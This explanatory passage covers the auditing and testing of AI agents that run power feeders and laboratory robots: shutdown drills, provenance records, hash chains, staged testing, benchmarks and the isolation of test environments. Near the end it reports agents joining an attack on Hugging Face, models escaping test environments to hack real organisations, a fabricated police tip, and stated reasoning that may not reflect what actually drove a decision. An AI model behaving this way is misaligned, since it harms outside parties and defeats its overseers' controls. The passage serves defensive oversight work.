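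An agent told to stop can still act if it keeps its tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, which checks that agents told to stop have lost access and stopped all activity. The drill should include agents working as a team. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. On the feeder, the drill would need evidence from the gate and the network that no agent, including any started by other agents, sent a command after the stop instruction.

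The US agencies recommend checking before a restart that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. One way to test the controls is to replay the incident using the evidence kept after the stop. If an agent had found a route to a plant's controller that bypassed the gate, engineers would resend the same commands in a test environment and confirm that the new block stops them. In the laboratory, a person also has to inspect the reactor, because the record of its contents may be wrong after an abort.

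## Audit trails and provenance

Engineers can replay an incident only if they kept evidence of it. An audit trail records who or what took each action, when and on what basis, so that people can examine it later. Provenance is the record of a piece of data's inputs, the process that made it and those responsible. The feeder's operator needs an audit trail to find out why a cap changed, and the chemist needs provenance to trace a yield back to the readings behind it.

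Records are necessary even when the results are good. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) points out that a correct action can rest on the wrong authority, an unsupported claim that a task is complete, or work that a later change has made out of date. On the feeder, a release might keep every voltage below 1.05 pu even though the agent's permission had expired an hour earlier. Salas's MATRIX software records which authority and facts each decision depends on. In controlled comparisons, workflows with and without MATRIX often reached the same outcomes, but only those with it consistently kept the evidence.

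MATRIX then failed a further test, in which its rule requiring work to be complete blocked far too many synthetic examples from outside the setting Salas had written it for. An organisation should therefore try such a rule on other people's records before using it to stop work.

### What one record has to hold

Suppose the agent first asked to raise the cap of plant 3 by 3 MW. The gate rejected this because a customer's meter put the result at 1.053 pu, and the agent then proposed 2 MW. The record of the second proposal might look like this:

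| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Feeder agent 2, using its own account |
| Delegated authority | The duty operator's permission to raise the cap of plant 3 by up to 3 MW until 12:30 |
| Versions | The language model, prompt, tool list, gate policy and network records in use |
| Inputs and their sources | Digital twin: 1.030 pu, from the state estimate. Customer's meter: 1.038 pu at 12:05:10 |
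| Proposed action | Raise the cap of plant 3 by 2 MW until 12:30, replacing the rejected proposal for 3 MW |
| Approval | The duty operator, by name, at 12:04:00, for this plant, amount and expiry time |
| Gate decision and reason | Passed at 12:05:20, because 1.038 + 0.010 = 1.048 pu, which is below 1.05 pu |
| Command and reply | Sent at 12:05:30, and the plant's controller confirmed the new cap one second later |
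| Measured effect | The same meter read 1.047 pu at 12:07:00 |

An audit trail should record the authority for each action separately, because an agent's ability to do something doesn't show that anyone allowed it. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of data management at the GlueX physics experiment, makes the same point about scripts, which don't gain scientific authority just by existing. It recommends letting agents request only registered workflows, each with a responsible owner and fixed limits on its inputs. An agent could then request an approved analysis without gaining the power to approve a calibration or delete data.

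Each approval also has to match its command, and a token can prove that it does. In one of Xia's experiments, the gate issued each approval with a token that tied it to particular caps and to the evidence the gate had used. When the token check was compulsory, the simulated grid carried out an approval only if its token matched the caps exactly. An auditor could use such a token to detect that an operator's approval for 2 MW had been attached to a command for 3 MW.

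Xia also tagged every tool output with its source, so an auditor can see whether the agent and the gate relied on the same solar-plant data. The auditor can easily check the gate's reason by adding 1.038 and 0.010, but checking the twin's 1.030 pu would require the state estimator, its settings and all its inputs. Even complete evidence may not reveal a motive, because, as Xia notes, a malicious change to a parameter looks the same as an accidental one.

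The agent shouldn't write this record alone, since it could leave out a step or describe it wrongly. The gate can record its decisions, and the metering system can record its readings. *Agent-Warden* (2026) runs inside the operating system's kernel, which handles every file access, and tracks which files an agent's processes touch. All these components need a shared identifier for the action. *ProvCards* (2026) lists the lack of such coordination as a common problem in scientific workflows, where each component records events separately, in its own format and level of detail.

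### From an instrument reading to a published figure

PROV is a standard for describing provenance, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three basic classes:

| Class | Meaning | Examples from the feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A piece of data or another thing | A meter reading, a proposal, a new cap |
| Activity | A process that uses or produces entities | A voltage study, the gate's check |
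| Agent | Whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity | The operator, the utility, the AI agent |

PROV's term "agent" covers people and organisations as well as AI agents. Standard relations connect PROV's classes. For example, the gate's check "used" the meter reading, and the decision "was generated by" the check.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this standard to AI agents. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run or model call as an activity. The record links each model call to its prompt, the model and its settings, and the response it produced. The agent's decision becomes an entity that later steps can use. Many agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the workflow, so nobody can trace a bad response to the results it affected.

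Suppose the chemist varies the temperature of the overnight synthesis and publishes a figure of the yields. The chain could run as follows:

1. An instrument measures a yield of 62% at 80 °C.
2. A script adds the reading to a table of results.
3. The orchestrator puts the table into a prompt.
4. A call to the language model uses the prompt and produces a response that suggests 75 °C.
5. The agent's tool turns the response into a decision to run the next synthesis at 75 °C.
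6. The robot carries out the synthesis, and the instrument measures a yield of 71%.
7. A plotting script uses both yields to draw the figure.

A reader can trace the second point in the figure back to the decision to try 75 °C, and from there to the first reading. If the first reading turns out to be wrong because of a bubble in the instrument, the chemist can also search forwards from it to find the first point in the figure, the decision to try 75 °C and everything that followed from that decision. The second yield may still be a sound measurement, but the reason for choosing 75 °C no longer holds.

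Souza and colleagues demonstrated their system on a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings, and a scoring routine rates them. An agent using GPT-4o then picks a setting, taking its earlier choices into account, so a mistake in one layer can affect all the later ones. The researchers showed how to trace a decision back to the sensor data, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and find the later decisions that depended on it.

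The demonstration doesn't show that the system can detect errors, because each search for an error starts after someone has noticed a bad decision. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The paper gives no figures for how much the recording slows a workflow.

### A forty-day deployment

*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a later deployment in a 40-day study of 360 pennycress plants, some of them treated with nickel. Cameras photographed the plants, a supercomputer measured them in the images, and an agent answered biologists' questions. Flowcept, the recording software that Souza and colleagues had extended for PROV-AGENT, captured agent decisions, model calls, generated code and computing jobs. It added less than 1% to the total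 running time.

That overhead is small for image analysis but might be too large for a runtime gate. One percent of a one-minute analysis is 0.6 seconds, more than 3,000 times as long as TwinGridShield's typical check of 0.18 milliseconds. The overhead of other systems is often unknown. *TRACEs* (2026), which stores provenance inside each data file so that the two can't get separated, leaves measuring its running time and storage to future work.

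The plant study's records also show why an agent's summary isn't enough. In one example, a biologist asks about the "best plants" in the last analysis. The agent answers "BESC-856" and calls it a phenotype (an observable trait), although it looks like the name of a plant line. The provenance card, a summary that the software builds from the records, gives the ranking formula as 1.0 times the plant's height, so "best" meant "tallest". A reader couldn't have known this from the agent's answer.

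All calls to language models in this system go through one gateway, so recording prompts doesn't depend on each programmer remembering to switch it on. In PROV-AGENT's implementation, a programmer marks each tool with a line of code, and a tool without that line would leave a gap in the record.

In *ControlA*, Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using such records while the work is still running. Their conceptual framework monitors the whole workflow, places safeguards on each agent, and uses provenance to detect an error early, contain it and recover. In the synthesis, the orchestrator could search forwards from a faulty reading and pause only the steps that depend on it. Salas's comparisons offer some support for this, because MATRIX limited recovery to the tasks that a change had affected.

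### Why the workflow took one branch

A list of completed steps shows that a robot ran experiment B after experiment A, but not why it ran B instead of C. Alnasir argues that when a model makes this choice, the record should include the reason. The record needs the model version, input, rule and resulting branch, and may also need the model's stated uncertainty and how earlier software prepared the input.

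Suppose a model scores microscope images of crystals from 0 to 1, and the workflow continues with any sample that scores at least 0.60. A crystal scores 0.62 and goes on to a costly measurement. Months later, the laboratory finds that the threshold should have been 0.65. If it recorded the scores and the threshold, it can list every sample that should not have continued without running the model again. If it recorded only "continued", it has to score all the images again, perhaps with a different version of the model.

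Alnasir observes that PROV-AGENT is mainly designed for agents built on large general-purpose models, whereas classifiers and numerical models also make decisions that affect the science. A general record has to cover both kinds of system, including decisions that involve no prompt or written response.

### Causal event records and clock errors

Zhang and colleagues, in their October 2026 proposal for self-driving laboratories, break each action into separate events. Each event has its own identifier, its status, two timestamps and the identifiers of the events that led to it, which they call its parents. The addition of the toxic reagent might produce these events:

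| Event | Type | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal | The latest airflow reading | The agent proposes adding 5 ml of reagent |
| 2 | Gate | 1 | The gate approves, with an airflow of 0.5 metres per second |
| 3 | Dispatch | 2 | The software sends the command to the dispenser |
| 4 | Acknowledge | 3 | The dispenser accepts the command |
| 5 | Complete | 4 | A balance confirms that 5 ml has left the bottle |

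A sixth type, "compensate", records an action that reverses or offsets an earlier one. If the record stops after event 4, the dispenser accepted the command but nothing confirmed the addition. A person then has to check the bottle before anyone repeats the command. The separate events also help to find the cause of a failure. A wrong reagent in event 1 points to the agent, and a missing event 5 suggests a problem with the dispenser or the balance. A refusal in event 2 means the gate worked as intended.

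Timestamps alone can give the wrong order. Suppose the hood's sensor records an airflow failure at 02:00:10, and the dispenser records that it opened the bottle at 02:00:30. It seems that the dispenser opened the bottle 20 seconds after the hood failed. But if the sensor's clock was 45 seconds slow, the hood really failed at

$$02{:}00{:}10 + 45\text{ s} = 02{:}00{:}55,$$

which is 25 seconds after the bottle opened. The first order would mean that the gate had failed, and the second that it had worked.

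The proposal therefore records each clock's offset, which is how far it differs from a reference clock, and its drift, which is how fast that difference grows. A clock that loses 1.5 seconds a day is 45 seconds slow after a month. The second timestamp comes from a monotonic clock, which only counts upwards and doesn't jump when someone corrects the time of day. If the laboratory knows each offset only to within a second, it can't use timestamps to order two events half a second apart. It can still use the recorded parents, because a dispatch that lists a gate decision as its parent must have come after that decision.

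The design also requires the software to save the proposal and the gate's decision before it sends a command. This prevents unrecorded actions, but a full disk can then stop an experiment. The stop sequence must not depend on the log, since the heater has to switch off even if the shutdown can't be recorded.

Zhang and colleagues' current software has only a basic log, which records when each message arrived, so its timestamps include any transmission delay. The clock corrections and the links between events are still proposals, and the team hasn't yet validated end-to-end replay. The software only adds entries to the log, but the researchers acknowledge that protecting the log from someone with administrator rights requires further access controls and tamper-evident storage.

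### How a hash chain works

A hash chain is one way to make changes to a log visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. Rafy's TwinGridShield records the network state, command, result and reason for each decision, and calculates

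$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the new record, $h_{t-1}$ is the digest stored with the previous record, $\|$ joins the two, and $H$ is the hash function. Each digest therefore depends on every earlier record.

Suppose someone changes the second of three records to make it seem that the operator approved 3 MW. The short digests below are invented for illustration.

| Record | Original text | Stored digest | Digest recalculated after the change |
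|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate rejects 3 MW | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Operator approves 2 MW, changed to 3 MW | 04ab | e95d |
| 3 | Gate passes 2 MW | b2f8 | 1d60 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that the digests no longer match from record 2 onwards. Record 3 is unchanged, but its digest differs because it depends on the digest of record 2.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also replace the stored digests with the recalculated ones, and the false chain then passes the test. The utility can prevent this by regularly sending the latest digest to a place where neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change it. If b2f8 is already stored there, a chain that ends in 1d60 must be false. Rafy's design relies on such a trusted checkpoint.

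| What happens to the log | Chain alone | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes an old record but not the digests | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changes an old record and recalculates all later digests | Missed | Detected if the record came before the checkpoint |
| Someone deletes the last records | Missed | Detected if the checkpoint covers them |
| A component writes a false record in the first place | Missed | Missed |
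| Nobody records an event | Missed | Missed |

Deleting the most recent records from a log leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The time between checkpoints therefore determines how much someone can remove unnoticed. At 2,000 proposals a day, about 83 records are exposed just before each hourly checkpoint, compared with one or two if checkpoints are made every minute.

A hash chain can only protect what the log contains, so auditors need evidence from outside the log to detect false or missing records. If the log contains 412 commands for plant 3 and the plant's controller received 413, one command went unrecorded or came by another route. If the log gives a meter reading of 1.038 pu, the auditor can compare it with the metering company's copy.

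Rafy's software generated a chain of 4,000 records that passed verification. In a separate test, changing one earlier decision made the verification fail. These tests show that the basic calculation works, but they didn't cover records deleted from the end of the chain or events that were never recorded.

### Replaying a run and running it again

To replay a run, engineers feed the model's recorded responses back into the rest of the workflow. If the agent's saved proposal was 2 MW and the saved meter reading was 1.038 pu, the gate should again calculate 1.048 pu and approve. A different decision means the gate's software, settings or data have changed. This test works even if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

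Running the model again answers a different question, namely what it would propose now. Because language models usually choose words partly at random, the answer may differ from the original, so a rerun can't prove what happened. Suppose a model makes a dangerous proposal in 5% of runs. The chance that 20 reruns all look harmless is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so the engineers could easily conclude that the original record was false.

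Some teams try to make a workflow repeatable by packaging its software in a container, a file that holds a program with everything it needs to run. Alnasir points out that this isn't enough, because the container doesn't identify the training data, the random numbers or the branches the workflow took, and calculations on graphics processors may still differ slightly between runs.

Saving the code that an agent writes lets researchers rerun an analysis without having the model draft the script again, so the model's randomness doesn't affect the rerun. In *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes software for recording and sharing AI-assisted research, the developers reran a saved script offline with its original input and reproduced two data tables exactly. Saved records can sometimes make a rerun unnecessary. *TRACEs* compares the provenance of differing results to rule out possible causes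 of the difference, such as a different software version, without repeating any computing job.

Replaying commands on real equipment is dangerous because a robot might add a reagent a second time. Zhang and colleagues propose three replay modes. A dry run only repeats the checks, a simulated replay sends the actions to a digital twin, and a hardware replay performs only permitted operations that a person has approved.

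### Why written reasoning isn't enough

Language models can write reasons for their decisions, but nothing in the way they produce text ensures that those reasons determined the decisions. An auditor therefore can't rely on the stated reasons alone as an explanation. One of Souza and colleagues' example searches retrieves a model's response to find the reasoning behind its choice, but the response shows only the reasons the model gave.

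Suppose the agent writes, "I propose 2 MW because the meter reads 1.038 pu." The record can show that the agent read the meter before making the proposal, but not that the reading affected the proposal, since the agent might have proposed 2 MW anyway. Engineers can test this by changing the reading to 1.045 pu and running the agent many times. A release of 2 MW would then raise the voltage to 1.055 pu, so an agent that really used the reading should propose less. If it still proposes 2 MW as often as before, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

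Xia used this kind of comparison to link some unsafe approvals to the note saying that verification wasn't required, regardless of the reasons the agents gave for approving. The method needs repeated runs, because a single difference could be due to chance, and it can't be used after the supplier retires the model.

Checking an agent's claims against the record of what it did is more practical for everyday use. In the plant study, a biologist can ask the system to compare a written report with the provenance card, which can expose a measurement that the report describes but nobody made. Rosendo and colleagues warn that the language model doing the comparison may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the report, so an expert still has to review the result.

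*AIPOCH Open-Science* keeps planned steps separate from completed ones, because a plan to run a control experiment isn't evidence that anyone ran it. It also ties each review to one version of a file. If a chemist approves a table and the agent then corrects two values, the approval doesn't cover the new version.

### Volume and confidentiality

Records of decisions take up little space. If each of the utility's 2,000 daily proposals needs 50 kilobytes, they add up to 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year. The plant laboratory, however, produces hundreds of gigabytes of raw data a day. A common solution is to keep large files in separate storage and put only their location and digest in the record. An auditor can later use the digest to confirm that a file is the original, but not to recover a deleted file. To save space, a laboratory might keep every decision record for as long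 as the rules require, but keep video only from runs with an alarm or an unexpected result.

Detailed records can also expose secrets. A prompt may contain a company's unpublished recipe, and frequent readings from a customer's meter may suggest when the house is empty. Alnasir warns that restricting access to the original data isn't enough, because a model trained on confidential data can contain some of it.

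When researchers share a session through *AIPOCH Open-Science*, they can leave out certain files. The package marks these as unavailable, so a reader can see that the evidence exists without seeing its content. The software blocks some omissions, for example when the confidential content also appears in another record that has to stay in the package.

Replacing a confidential value with its digest may not hide it. If a voltage lies between 0.900 and 1.100 pu and the meter reports three decimal places, there are only 201 possible values. Anyone can calculate all 201 digests and see which one matches. The utility can prevent this by appending a long random number to each value before calculating the digest, and storing that number separately under restricted access. If the hash chain contains only these digests, the utility can later delete a customer's readings without breaking the chain,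 but an auditor can then no longer check the decisions that relied on them.

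## Testing before deployment and after changes

Records of past runs can explain an incident and provide the first tests for a new agent. Tests on records and in simulation are cheap and safe, but they leave out part of the real system. Because testing on the complete, real feeder puts customers' equipment at risk, operators can introduce an agent in stages, giving it more influence over the equipment only after it passes the previous stage. The May 2026 guidance on agents is similarly cautious. The web-agent company TinyFish quotes it as saying that, until evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

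### Six stages

The table shows a possible sequence for the feeder. The numbers are illustrative. An operator should set its own before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Result that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Misread measurements, badly formed commands | Over 90 recorded days, every proposal is well formed and uses the right measurements |
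| Simulation | Effects of the agent's own actions, including during rare faults | The gate stops all of 3,000 independent unsafe requests |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, lost messages, wrong units | A real controller restores the old cap after 100 of 100 broken connections |
| Read-only operation beside staff | Bad data and unusual situations that the simulation left out | For 60 days, the twin's predictions for the operators' own releases stay within 0.005 pu of the meters |
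| Advice | Whether staff notice bad proposals and have time to study them | Operators refuse 30 of 30 planted unsafe proposals |
| Bounded action | Real effects of the agent's decisions | After three months of releases of up to 1 MW at one plant, no meter has read above 1.05 pu, so the limit can rise |

Recorded data can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If an operator released 1 MW last Tuesday, the records contain the voltage that followed, but testers need a simulation to estimate the voltage if an agent had released 2 MW instead. Running the agent read-only on live data has the same limit because staff still make the decisions, but it exposes the agent to late and missing readings that someone may have corrected in the archive.

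In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real controllers or devices to a simulated environment. On the feeder, a solar plant's controller would receive the new cap while a computer simulated the voltages. If the agent sends "2,000", meaning kilowatts, and the controller reads it as megawatts, this test can reveal the mistake. A simulation written by the same team may miss it because it uses kilowatts on both sides.

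For the overnight synthesis, the laboratory could test the robot with coloured water before it handles the toxic reagent. This test would show whether the robot opens the right vessel, but not whether the real mixture overheats. The first real syntheses should therefore be done in the daytime with a chemist present, and the laboratory should run a reaction overnight only after several safe daytime runs.

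After a failure, engineers should return the agent to the earliest test stage that could have caught the problem. If a late meter reading causes a bad release during bounded action, they have to add late readings to the simulation. They also need new test cases, because the repair may have improved the agent only on the old ones.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a gate misses an unsafe request with probability $p$. If $n$ trials are independent, the chance that it misses none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

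$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 500 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Only trials with unsafe requests count, because a failure means the gate let an unsafe request through. TwinGridShield's test had no failures in 500 trials, but only 421 of the requests were unsafe, so the failure rate could be as high as about 0.7%.

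If one failure occurs in $n$ trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 4,700 trials. A gate that meets this requirement can still fail the test. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which the process industry's IEC 61511 is based, sets bands for how often a safety function may fail when needed. The last column gives the number of failure-free trials required to show that a function fails less often than each band's upper limit.

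| Safety integrity level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Clean independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

An upper bound of 0.6% is in the band for level 2, but 500 trials without a failure don't alone qualify a gate for that level. The standard also has requirements for how engineers design the function and control mistakes in its software, and it covers the whole function, from the sensor to the equipment that carries out the action.

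These bands also apply only to functions that the equipment needs no more than once a year. Suppose the agents at a utility make two unsafe proposals a day. A gate that misses 0.1% of them lets one through about every 500 days, or roughly $8 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. The standard limits dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent use, and even level 1 requires fewer than $10^{-5}$. The gate's failure rate, which is at the edge of level 3 in the table, would therefore be about eight times the limit for level 1.

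At two unsafe proposals a day, collecting 3,000 of them on the real feeder would take more than four years. Most of the trials therefore have to come from simulation, where they may not be independent. If engineers take 300 trials from each of ten recorded days, the trials from one day share the same weather and the same faulty sensors. With $m$ trials per day and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number is roughly

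$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For 3,000 trials and a correlation of 0.1, this gives only 97, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

More trials won't reveal an error that the test shares with the gate. TwinGridShield's main test used the gate's own line ratings to judge commands, so it couldn't have revealed a mistake in those ratings. Engineers therefore need a second model of the grid for testing, preferably from a different team and with deliberately wrong records and measurements.

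The bound also fails when an adversary chooses the cases. Suppose a gate fails in one feeder state out of 10,000. Random trials would put its failure rate at 0.01%, but an attacker who can bring about that state will succeed almost every time. Attacks tailored to Xia's gate got far more unsafe requests through than the original attack. Xia also cites NRT-Bench, in which adversarial testing caused teams of language models operating a simulated nuclear control room to lose critical safety functions.

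### Benchmarks and testbeds for the grid

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and scoring. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous double failures on a standard 39-bus power network. Any two of the network's 46 lines and transformers can fail together, which gives 1,035 pairs. An agent could run exact checks on only 80 pairs, and then had to report the 20 it considered worst. A hidden evaluator calculated all 1,035 and gave credit only for correct pairs that the agent had checked.

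| Method | Share of the true worst 20 checked and reported |
|---|---|
| Script that picks pairs of heavily loaded branches | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% |

The best language model, GPT-5.5, found about six of the 20 worst pairs, while a simple script found about ten. GPT-5.5 was also much less consistent than the script across the eight versions of the network. Command-R checked 13.1% of the worst pairs but formally submitted a report for only one of the eight versions. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for it.

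The benchmark uses a simplified calculation without voltages, so a good score wouldn't show that an agent can keep the feeder below 1.05 pu. Xia points out that the benchmark also never corrupts the agent's evidence. Mylonas and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the method, not a final ranking of models.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, covers what happens in the seconds after a disturbance. It gave agents a solar plant model that failed all eight quality tests because its controller reacted too strongly. The agents could change only four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten of their runs, and Haiku 4.5 did so in nine.

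In another task, agents used similar past cases to estimate the severity of ten short circuits, simulated the three they considered worst and tested remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven and a small Qwen model in none. Most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures came from operating the simulator rather than from judging the short circuits.

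Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the difference between nine and ten successes means little. Every run also used the same ten short circuits. The scores therefore measure how reliably a model repeats one case. An operator would need to test a model on many different cases to learn how it handles new ones.

*PowerBench* (2026) helps locate agents' errors. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so better access to data wouldn't have prevented them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers many kinds of engineering decision, but its checks are short calculations that don't use a grid simulator.

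A fixed set of tasks can't show how an agent will behave with a particular utility's tools and instructions. The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity and emergency office, CESER (2026), addressed this with Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. It extends Mjölnir, which CESER launched in April to test AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. Stormbreaker's users can change one component at a time, such as the prompt or a tool, and measure the effect, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. On the feeder, engineers could delay the meter readings by one, two and then five minutes, and set the measurements' expiry time well below the delay at which proposals become unsafe. CESER announced the testbed without publishing any scores.

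### A protocol for laboratories

Zhang and colleagues' proposal for auditable self-driving laboratories includes L3-Bench, a protocol for testing laboratory agents. Its tasks cover dilution, titration (adding one solution to another until a measurement reaches a target) and recovery from faults such as a dropped container. The test conditions include normal operation, changed measurements, a substituted device and deliberate faults.

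The protocol scores complete runs, from the request to completion or a safe stop, because a successful grip by the robot says little about the whole experiment. It measures the physical result, the share of operations with at least one safety violation, and the cost in time:

$$C = t + \eta_1 n_{\text{retry}} + \eta_2 n_{\text{human}}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the run, $n_{\text{retry}}$ the number of retries and $n_{\text{human}}$ the number of human interventions. The laboratory fixes the penalties $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ before the test. If a run takes 600 minutes and has two retries, each with a ten-minute penalty, and one intervention with a 30-minute penalty, its cost is 650 minutes. Because interventions add to the cost, an agent can't appear fast by relying on the technician.

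Runs without accidents are weak evidence of safety if the tests contained no hazards. L3-Bench therefore calls for labelled faults and for measurements of the share of hazardous actions that the gate blocked, its false alarms and the time needed to reach a safe state. To measure what the gate contributes, researchers may switch it off only in simulation or in a hardware-in-the-loop test after a risk assessment. A laboratory can't yet use L3-Bench to choose an agent, because the team has defined the protocol but hasn't finished the experiments.

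### When tests reached real systems

A test environment is safe only if it is isolated from all other systems. In the summer of 2026, several companies found that theirs were not. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites.

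Nobody has a reliable count of the escapes. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar says the four companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, the total is likely over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred.

In Anthropic's case, according to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The same could happen in a hardware-in-the-loop test on the feeder if engineers believe a controller is connected only to the simulator when it is still linked to a real plant. The agent's commands would then change real voltages.

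The test team has to verify the test system's isolation independently of the agent. Before each test, a person can try to connect from the test system to an outside computer that the team controls, and confirm at both ends that the connection failed. For physical equipment, unplugging the network cable is more convincing than blocking the connection in software. During the test, staff can check that the real plants' controllers receive no commands from the test system.

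Monitoring has to continue because an escape may go unnoticed. TechRadar reports that a fabricated tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government health website. The Australian government's review of the breach made 18 recommendations, including considering mandatory reporting deadlines, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government accepted them and plans to require developers of the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation, though it hasn't published draft legislation.

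In response to these incidents, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends infrastructure that testers discard after one use, a strict list of permitted network connections, and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. Testers should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently. They should also have both people and AI systems test the controls beforehand, but use AI for this only where an action outside the intended scope couldn't harm critical systems. For a utility, that rules out letting an AI attacker probe the live control network.

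The agencies also define near-misses, events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent tries to contact a real plant and fails because someone happened to unplug the cable, the attempt is a useful warning. According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance also suggests placing canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds, and tests should start only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

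Using AI to monitor agents has limits, because the monitor and the agent may share blind spots. Yet Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in test environments. They do so because there is too much data for people to read. A utility's tests produce far less data, so its staff could examine every attempted connection themselves.

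Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends that organisations test their emergency shutdown procedures and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. It covers tests of AI in cyber security and excludes production environments, so a utility can apply it to early testing but needs other controls once its agent acts on a feeder.

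### What a change invalidates

A test result applies only to the system that engineers tested. To find out which results survive a change, they can use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For the feeder, the main claim might be that no release approved by the gate raises a customer's voltage above 1.05 pu. It depends on narrower claims:

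| Claim | Evidence | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Every new cap passes through the gate | Static check, failed attempts to get around the gate | New tool, network connection or workflow step |
| The gate applies the right rule | Approved cases and their verdicts | New or changed rule |
| The gate starts from the right voltage | Calibration records, comparison with independent meters | New sensor or data supplier |
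| The twin predicts the rise correctly | Meter readings after earlier releases | New solar plant, rewired line, changed network records |
| Unsafe proposals are rare enough for the gate and staff | Read-only operation, counts of rejected proposals | New model version, prompt or tool |

When the language model is updated, the evidence about the gate's rule and the twin's predictions still applies, since neither uses the model, but the number of unsafe proposals may change. Suppose the gate misses 0.5% of unsafe proposals. If the old model made two a day, one got through about every 100 days. If the new model makes 20 a day, one gets through about every ten days, even though the gate hasn't changed. The new model may also make kinds of proposal that the gate's tests didn't cover, so engineers should add some of these to the tests.

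A new tool can give the agent a way around the gate, so engineers should repeat the static check and try to bypass the gate with the tool from the agent's account. The tool may also change the agent's choices, even in tasks that don't need it, so engineers can't rely on the old success rates.

Replacing a sensor can make a rule stop working, even if the new sensor is accurate. Suppose the old meter reported the voltage at one moment and the new one reports an average over 15 minutes. If the voltage is 1.055 pu for five minutes and 1.035 pu for ten, the new meter reports about 1.042 pu. The gate detects no violation, although customers' voltage was too high for five minutes.

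A stricter rule can also cause failures. If a chemist lowers the temperature limit in the overnight synthesis from 85 °C to 75 °C, the mixture cannot reach the 80 °C that the procedure requires. The workflow still satisfies its safety property, but it waits until its deadline and aborts. After a rule change, engineers therefore have to test both whether the gate blocks the right actions and whether runs can still finish.

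A supplier may also update a hosted model without announcing it. Under the laboratory proposal, the record of each run would include a digest of the model, the software versions and the calibration, but a supplier may not provide a digest of a model on its own servers. In that case, the operator can run a fixed set of test cases every day to detect changes. With 200 cases and a normal failure rate of 1%, about two should fail each day. An alarm set to go off at six or more failures would give a false alarm on about 2% of days. If the failure rate rose to 5%, the alarm would detect the change on the first day about 94% of the time.

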